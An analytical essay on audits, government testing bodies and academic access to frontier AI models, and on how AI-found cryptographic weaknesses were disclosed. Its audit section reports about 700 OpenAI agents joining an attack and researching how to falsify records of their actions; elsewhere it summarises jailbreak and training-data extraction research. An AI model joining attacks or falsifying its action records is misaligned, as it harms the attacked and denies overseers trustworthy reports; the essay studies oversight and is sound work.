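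In January 2026 the group thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. If large investments began soon, it thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. That schedule looks optimistic. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* warned in September that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

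### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, although later White House statements list SpaceX, another Musk company, in xAI's place. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

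- controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said the companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

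A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines don't specify how thorough an audit must be, so one company could hire a firm for a three-week test while another opened its internal records for years. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

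Two of the companies had made arrangements before the deadlines existed. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. If the access is as broad as it sounds, METR should be able to look into things that no report mentions, which was difficult in its earlier reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

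On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and thinks the assessors are good choices. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to embed evaluators with the access of an employee, and Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of that.

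### Are auditors independent if companies choose them?

A company that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for a company's business may start rubber-stamping its claims, as they believe happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. In other industries, rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that served only the six signatories of the Accord, and earned the same amount from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each one, which exceeds both thresholds.

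METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem because its policy is not to take payment from companies for such assessments, but it still needs their permission for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever power it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

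METR itself provides the best evidence that dependence on access matters. In its OpenAI report, METR admitted it worried that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this worry had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

Those conclusions were unflattering to OpenAI. METR reported that about 700 of the company's agents had joined the attack, and that agents had researched how to falsify the records of what they did. But the investigation's scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, subjects on which a company has much to lose. Together, these facts suggest that pressure from companies is more likely to affect which questions an evaluator asks, and how it words the answers, than to make it report something false.

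Written standards help somewhat. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that includes METR, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the results. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while hoping to work for the company it is evaluating. He also argues that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators.

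Barring everyone with industry ties from auditing would leave very few auditors who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which lead auditors own no shares in the company and recent employees work only on narrow technical tasks. Such ties are hard to avoid even for Brundage's own institute, AVERI, which has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. He sees the donors as insiders who want more accountability, though a critic could call the donations a conflict of interest.

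Large professional firms have fewer personal ties to AI researchers, but they earn their living from auditing. Avani Desai, who runs one of these firms and sells AI assessments, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair, though Desai has a commercial interest in stricter requirements for auditors. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

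The money for an audit could also come from a source other than the company, such as an insurer, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry. An insurer has a good reason to want an honest audit, because it would lose money if the audit missed a serious danger. That reason is weaker for a catastrophe so large that the insurer could never cover the damage.

A field experiment in India gives some reason to think such changes work. In the state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely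 report that a factory had met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new source of payment. Chimney emissions are also much easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI company.

Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors, and in January 2026 probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models. Even with a small pool, a central body could pay the auditors and decide when their access ends, so that a company unhappy with a report couldn't cut off the people who wrote it.

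## Whether the receiving government body can be trusted

A government testing center doesn't live on fees from AI companies, so it avoids one of the main worries about private auditors. But it answers to politicians, and it may belong to a department that buys a company's models or can take them off the market. Companies and the public both need such a body to have four qualities, for different reasons:

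| Quality | Why the company needs it | Why the public needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Testers who misread the evidence could hold up a safe model | The same testers could pass a dangerous one |
| Security against leaks | Rivals could get its secrets | Criminals could learn how to misuse the model |
| Independence from politics | A hostile official could use an admitted weakness against it | A friendly official could bury a bad result |
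| Independence from the companies | Testers who used to work for a rival could favor that rival | Testers who hope for a job in the industry could go easy on it |

The qualities that make a government body trustworthy can conflict. Tighter security usually means that fewer people read the evidence, so fewer people can catch a mistake in it. The hardest conflict is between competence and independence from the companies, because many of the people best able to judge frontier models learned how by working for a company that builds them.

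### Expertise that comes from the companies

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued for expert institutions in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

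Britain's AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical staff and £66 million a year. It said in mid-2026 that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and that its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

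Former insiders can bring a company's assumptions with them even if they don't want to help their old employer. Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind for AISI and became its chief scientist, describes this in *Reflections on AISI*. He used to think that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside an AI company. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He thinks habit and groupthink keep the companies' safety work within a fairly narrow range of strategies. His essay also invites readers to apply for jobs at AISI, so he has a reason to praise independent research. But his account is more credible because he is criticizing his own earlier judgment.

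The American center, CAISI, has the same difficulty. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. CAISI also has much less money than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The figures are roughly consistent, because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan to the $10 million that CAISI gets from Congress each year.

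A testing body can bar staff from reviewing their former employers, but a small body may then have nobody left who knows the company's systems well. A larger staff, drawn from several companies and from universities, makes this problem easier to manage, so independence depends partly on having a bigger budget.

### CAISI's leadership in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic.

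OpenAI or Google could reasonably have worried about giving secrets to Burns, who had just left Anthropic, a competitor. The usual remedy is for the director to stay out of decisions about that company. If officials removed Burns because they disliked Anthropic, they made CAISI's leadership depend on which companies they favored and did nothing to make the center more impartial.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, left after three months. According to Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without explaining it, although sources told Axios that he had resigned. Arvind Raman became CAISI's acting head while continuing to direct its parent agency, NIST. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

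CAISI's technical work continued but had little influence. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government imposed export controls in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people the president listens to, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and the former AI czar David Sacks. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

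The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office led by Sean Cairncross, took a larger role. It hosted industry meetings about Anthropic's Mythos model in April, and Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports in June. According to Lawfare, he acknowledged at his confirmation hearing that he lacked a "technical background in cyber" and pointed instead to his work at organizations that hackers had attacked. Many cybersecurity professionals endorsed him, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin.

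A director can rely on expert staff, but several of Cairncross's staff were leaving. GovExec (2026) reported that the office's head of policy and a deputy had left, and that morale had fallen, partly because people in government and industry had misgivings about the office's handling of AI and cybersecurity.

In October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the center, by then called CAISSI, report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information, gives two explanations. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help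 manage the center six months earlier. If both are right, shared management had not worked well.

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics in the story fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the center could gain prominence and perhaps funding.

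The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership. This response doesn't settle whether officials can change test results they dislike.

The supporters have a good point, because independent findings don't protect anyone if decision-makers ignore them. Closeness to a national leader isn't necessarily harmful. AISI's Jade Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser, which Transformer counts among AISI's advantages. The danger is that politicians control what testers conclude or disclose. AISI publishes research that outsiders can check, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports, so the public would struggle to notice if the White House softened one.

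A testing body is also accountable to legislators. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. In September the chair of a House of Commons committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet, and had then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

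No law sets out CAISSI's duties, so the center is easy to move or sideline. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write those duties into law and raise the center's authorized funding to $20 million. It also calls for a study of whether to take the center out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, since the department's main mission is to promote economic growth. A law would give the staff some stability, but a president who chose the director could still put pressure on the center.

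### The Pentagon as customer and adversary

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. Two months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was also considering having the Pentagon test the safety of AI models that federal, state and local governments use. The order that Trump signed in June instead let the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered". The Pentagon had both blacklisted Mythos's developer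 and used its model, and the NSA would now help judge how dangerous the developer's future models were.

A government can be an AI company's customer, its safety tester and its opponent in a dispute, and these roles can conflict. A customer that depends on a model may play down its dangers, or want to keep using an ability that a safety tester would restrict. A department in a dispute with the company could treat an honest report of a weakness as proof that the department was right, or use the report to bargain over a contract.

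A company whose models the Pentagon tests should ask for a use limit that keeps the results from officials who buy models or decide whom to blacklist. The Pentagon could also use clean teams, as companies do before a merger. Both measures work only if senior officials respect them, because the testers and the buyers ultimately answer to the same secretary.

CAISI looks like a safer recipient because it doesn't buy models on the Pentagon's scale or fine anyone. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which formally imposed the June export controls on Anthropic. Transformer's account suggests that CAISI's tests had little to do with that decision. Still, a company that gave CAISI frank evidence about a jailbreak could worry about who else in the department would read it.

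### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

Few other bodies can match the NSA's expertise in hacking, so it is a natural choice to assess whether an AI model is dangerously good at it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

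Suppose a fault in the NSA's testing software makes a model fail tasks it can do. The model's score falls below the threshold for early government review, so the developer releases it without one. The agency has no reason to doubt its own test, and outsiders can't repeat it because the benchmark is classified. A second team with security clearances might find the fault by running the same tests on its own equipment.

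The criticism slightly overstates the NSA's power, since the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency help develop the benchmark and set the threshold. But the NSA's director makes the final decision on each model. According to the June letter from Senator Budd's office, the order also lets the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A developer might therefore not learn enough to challenge a result.

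The agency may also gain from designating a model as covered, because designation can give the government up to 30 days of early access. An intelligence agency that wants an early look at powerful hacking tools has some reason to favor a low threshold for designation.

The Federation proposes that the Pentagon use federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, work mainly for government sponsors. They already have secure buildings and staff who know AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal officials with clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do for cloud services under FedRAMP.

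This would probably catch technical errors and make it harder for companies to influence the results, but it would do less to limit the NSA's influence. The Federation counts the centers' existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, but those relationships also give the centers a reason not to embarrass the agencies. An extra assessor would also take time and money, though the Federation considers the cost manageable because the Pentagon already has contracts with the centers. The arrangement would be stronger if the NSA's director had to give written reasons for overruling an assessor, and if congressional committees could read them.

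The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organizations that get a covered model early. NIST would consult the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency and base the criteria on an organization's function. A power company could then see whether it qualified and what it would have to show.

Criteria for choosing early-access partners matter more now that the government has a say in the choice. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI need government approval for the partners in their early-access programs, whom the companies used to choose themselves. The White House says participation is voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

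### What one government may pass to another

A government that a company trusts with its secrets may want to share them with other governments. Frontier developers operate in Britain and the United States, which gives those countries' AI safety institutes access to them that most foreign institutes lack. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asked what the two institutes should pass on to an international network of AI safety institutes.

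Institutes that share information and agree on testing methods make fewer conflicting demands on companies, avoid duplicating work, and give developers less reason to move to a country with weak standards. But if companies see an institute passing on too much, they may stop giving it anything they aren't legally required to share.

Under Thurnherr's framework, the institute asks two questions about each piece of information that would be useful to share. The first is whether it could include a company's proprietary secrets. The second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information. If either is yes, it shouldn't share it with the whole network for now. Otherwise, it should decide case by case.

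| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No brainers", which institutes share by default | Testing standards, definitions of an AI incident, testing software, lessons about running an institute |
| "Gray area", which they decide case by case | Early research findings, forecasts of future capabilities, detailed testing methods, test results after a model's release |
| "High trust", which they don't give the network by default | Reports of cyberattacks on developers, test results before a model's release, early access to models, model weights |

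The risk of a leak depends on how many governments receive the information as well as on what they receive. If ten governments each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Thurnherr therefore allows institutes to share high-trust information with a few close allies. The framework is deliberately provisional. Its categories are broad, so two test results may belong in different tiers if one gives only a score and the other explains how to obtain the dangerous answer.

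The developer with the biology jailbreak could face this problem after telling CAISI. The method belongs in the highest tier, since a leak could help someone misuse a model. CAISI might reasonably share it with AISI, which has experience testing biology safeguards, but not with the whole network. CAISI could share a general description of the weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it. Before handing anything over, the developer should get written terms stating which governments may receive the method and whether CAISI must ask before sharing it. The developer could also tell AISI directly, unless the US government objected.

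### The US request to keep new models from AISI

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that an opposition leader raised the decision with the prime minister in the House of Commons. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, which suggests that Anthropic was not simply declining a voluntary test.

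*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Director's office made the request. Its aim, according to a senior official in the administration, was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also said it was "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

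Anthropic had said that only a set of American organizations had access to Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to reach domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had kept a model from AISI. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg on the request, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so what OpenAI did is less clear.

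A reasonable argument for the request is that a model very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and each additional recipient adds some risk of a leak. But requiring American review first can effectively ban British testing before release. If the American review takes 30 days and the developer launches the next day, AISI gets almost no time with the model while its findings could still change the launch.

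The United States would also lose AISI's help in finding weaknesses in models that many Americans use. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. The companies chose what to list, and CAISI may have found problems that stayed secret, but an American review alone might have missed some of the weaknesses AISI found.

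The administration dropped the request within weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI their models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credits lobbying by Narayan for the change and says it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

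The developers can share again but don't have to. CAISI and AISI had a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, but the White House still interrupted AISI's access. A firmer agreement could limit how long an American review takes and guarantee AISI some time with each model before launch. The two governments would still need the developers' consent, since AISI can't require them to provide a model.

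## What university and other outside researchers can see and publish

University researchers can't require a company to provide a model either, and they have less to offer in return. They have no regulatory powers and no rival model whose secrets they could trade. They also need to publish, whereas a government tester can do useful work without telling the public anything. Universities hire and promote people largely for their published work, and scientists trust a result more after replication, when somebody else repeats the study and gets the same answer.

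Replication is difficult when a company controls the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was shutting down Codex, a programming model that about a hundred papers had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them, but it was not required to.

Companies can learn a lot from outsiders. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found strings of odd-looking text that made openly available models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, although the researchers had no access to the internals of those models. Universities also employ toxicologists, psychologists and other specialists whom few AI companies would keep on staff, and they can study questions that no company would fund.

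Besides leaks, companies worry about bad press, especially if a paper on a product's worst answers comes out the week the product launches. Structured access reduces the risk of leaks, but the timing of papers is harder to settle because the company wants to control publication, which is the academic's goal.

### Ways for researchers to get access

| Route | Who selects the researchers | What they see | Who can stop publication |
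|---|---|---|---|
| Research credits from a company | The company | Mostly the models that customers use | Usually nobody, though the company can close an account |
| Invited bug bounties | The company | A model, and the questions it is supposed to refuse | The company, through a nondisclosure agreement |
| The NIST consortium | NIST | Whatever members bring to the joint work | Depends on the research agreement |
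| Government grants | The funding agency, usually advised by other scientists | Whatever the researchers can get elsewhere | Rarely anyone, unless the government classifies the work |
| Visiting posts | The host company or agency | Internal models and data needed for the project | Usually the host |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given researchers free credits to use their models. These researchers can usually publish, but they see little more than a paying customer does.

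Bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws, can involve more sensitive tests. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got its model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It chose the participants and required them to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. The bounty may well have made the model safer, but the agreement kept the findings out of public research.

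The NIST consortium has more than 200 members, including universities and companies. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* quotes Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Amazon, BP and the Cleveland Clinic, among others, and members write mostly about developing guidelines, tools and ways to measure safety. Joining doesn't entitle a university to examine a company's unreleased model. Members also sign a cooperative research agreement, which can keep some results confidential for years. The government also influences what members study. In March 2025 Wired reported that a new version of the agreement no longer listed AI safety or fairness among the expected work and instead included reducing "ideological bias".

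Researchers with government grants are freer to publish. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the US government leaves the results of the basic research it funds unrestricted as far as possible, and classifies them if national security requires secrecy. But a grant doesn't give researchers access to a company's model, so many academics study models whose developers publish the weights. They can't be sure that their findings apply to closed models with different safeguards.

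Outside researchers see the most when they take a visiting post at a company. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson spent two years at OpenAI, on leave from the University of Texas, working on a hidden statistical watermark to identify text written by ChatGPT. He explained the idea in a public lecture in 2022, but OpenAI had not released the working tool when his leave ended in 2024, so other researchers couldn't test how easy the watermark was to remove.

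### Protection for uninvited testing

Many researchers test models without joining any program. A company's terms of service may forbid what a safety test requires, such as trying to get dangerous answers, and the company can close the tester's account or threaten to sue. In August 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising.

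*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies for two promises. A legal safe harbor would commit a company not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect those people's accounts from suspension. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one, the paper suggests letting trusted universities vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the paper found the scope unclear.

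The second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers how flaws are reported. Researchers would fill in a standard report, companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, and a coordination center would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. At present, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to find the right contact at each company.

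Some researchers already follow coordinated disclosure, a computer security practice in which they tell the company first and publish after a fixed period. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later.

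The EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, is the widest adoption of these ideas so far. Signatories promise not to sue independent evaluators who test their models and publish the findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone. A signatory may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless the findings would materially increase a serious risk. This exception is reasonable for a biology jailbreak, but the company is the first to judge whether it applies. Signatories also write the criteria for which evaluators get free access.

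The developer that has found a way around its own biology safeguards could offer the university laboratory similar terms. The laboratory would test the method on the developer's computers, so the university would not hold a copy. They would agree beforehand on a publication deadline, and that the developer could remove the method and the working prompts from the paper but not change its conclusions. Without a deadline, the developer could postpone the paper indefinitely by delaying the fix.

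### What happened when Facebook shared its data

Social Science One, a partnership that academics founded with Facebook in 2018, tried to stop the company from controlling what researchers said about it. A small commission of senior academics could see confidential information about Facebook's data but gave up the right to publish from it. The commission helped decide which data to release and which questions to study. Other academics applied for the data and could publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations paid for their research.

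This settled who could stop publication, but Facebook still prepared the data. It did not release the main collection until February 2020, partly because of worries about users' privacy. By then, some of the foundations had threatened to withdraw. The collection described how people had viewed and shared about 38 million web addresses.

In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that data Facebook had given researchers didn't match a report it had published separately. Researchers had been using the data for a year and a half. Facebook then admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, the ones whose political leanings it couldn't clearly identify. A study of how Americans shared false news would therefore have described only the more political half. Facebook apologized for what it called a technical error, and there is no good evidence that it was anything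 else. Freedom to publish had not protected the researchers from publishing wrong results. An AI company could cause the same problem, even with good intentions, by giving a university only a selection of its incident records.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so access doesn't depend on a partnership. A national regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, then asks the platform for what they need to study serious risks to society. The platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must suggest another way to provide the data. To get access, researchers must promise to make their results public free of charge.

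The EU's Digital Services Act dates from 2022, but researchers could request non-public data under it only from October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Enforcement began with a less demanding right in the same article, access to data that is already public. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. A legal right evidently doesn't make reluctant companies cooperate quickly, but it does let researchers complain to a regulator. The EU's AI Act gives academics no equivalent right to examine AI models, although the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate them.

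### Safety research that companies don't publish

Companies also do safety research that never reaches other scientists. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically important papers for six months. Its sources said the company had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company did not block papers about security vulnerabilities.

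Failed experiments are probably the largest part of this hidden research, and the easiest to share. Suppose a company discovers that a promising way to detect deceptive answers doesn't work, and doesn't tell anyone. If five university groups then spend six months each on the same idea, they lose a total of two and a half years of work that a one-page note could have saved. Sharing the result with the Frontier Model Forum's members wouldn't help, because the universities don't belong to it. A company might still prefer to keep its failures secret, because rivals could learn from them which ideas to skip.

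### Two ways of disclosing cryptographic research

In November and December 2026, Anthropic handled two sets of cryptographic findings very differently. The first set was about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of the new post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers, are secure only if certain lattice problems are hard to solve.

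Anthropic gave these results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on November 16, two weeks before publishing them. CIRG has 21 members, mostly university cryptographers, who advise on how to disclose a break. The group was ready to explain the results on the day they were published. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. The group advised organizations to keep moving to the standards.

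On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced separate weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The companies reported them to the US government, and the NSA had mentioned them publicly on December 2. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms or said how badly the weaknesses damaged them.

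People guessed instead, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of the guesses. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both main methods of protecting web traffic were affected. A cryptography programmer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be a new attack on a common type of cryptography based on elliptic curves. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

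### The case for telling the government first

A working attack on widely used encryption could expose bank transfers, private messages and state secrets, and replacing the encryption takes years. The government runs many of the most sensitive systems, can warn the operators of others, and employs experts who can compare a finding with classified knowledge. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it.

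Briefing academics as well would have increased the risk of a leak, and there was a small leak about the lattice results. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title, a short code that would later let him prove he had known it. A good hash can't be reversed, but anyone can guess a title, hash it and check for a match. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, Michael DeBono did this with two AI models, one of them Anthropic's, and found the title before the paper came out. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it. The leak did little harm, but if the paper had been about a practical attack, criminals might have learned from its title where to look.

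### The case for telling academic cryptographers early

Outside experts can catch mistakes that a company misses. In March 2026 Google announced a quantum method for breaking a form of elliptic-curve encryption with about a twentieth of the quantum bits that experts had thought necessary. It kept the method secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic demonstration that it had such a method. Bischoff recounts in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* how a team led by Keegan Ryan found that the proof system would also accept false claims, including an attack that performed none of the necessary logical operations. The method stayed secret for only a few days and was already known when Google corrected the proof in April.

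Academics could similarly have checked the companies' assurance that the December weaknesses pose no immediate threat. Instead, the public has to trust two companies with a stake in the answer and the NSA, which protects American communications but also breaks other people's codes. An unrepaired weakness can help it break them. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information.

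Delay also does harm even if no attack is ready. The NSA warned, in a notice quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A hospital or law firm whose records must stay private for decades needs to know soon which of its systems to replace. Soghoian fears that organizations without this information will rush the work and break important systems.

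The lattice results are an imperfect precedent because they posed no practical danger, so a leak would have mattered less. Also, some members of the review group work in France, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore, and a US agency worried about foreign spies might have objected to briefing them.

The government was still the right first recipient, but it is harder to defend issuing the warning when no independent cryptographer could publicly vouch for it. VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. That would probably have left time to brief a few cryptographers, though the companies have not said when they found the weaknesses. Soghoian understands that some experts know the details but are sworn to secrecy. If so, academics had some access but lacked permission to speak.

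A few of them could have named the affected family of algorithms and said whether "no immediate threat" was fair, while keeping the method secret. Naming the family would have helped attackers a little, but outsiders were already drawing conclusions from the NSA's guidance, so withholding the name probably gave less protection than it seemed to.

### New limits on cryptographic research

The government has since moved from controlling disclosure toward controlling the research itself. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research, and that new rules could require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings. The NSA denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

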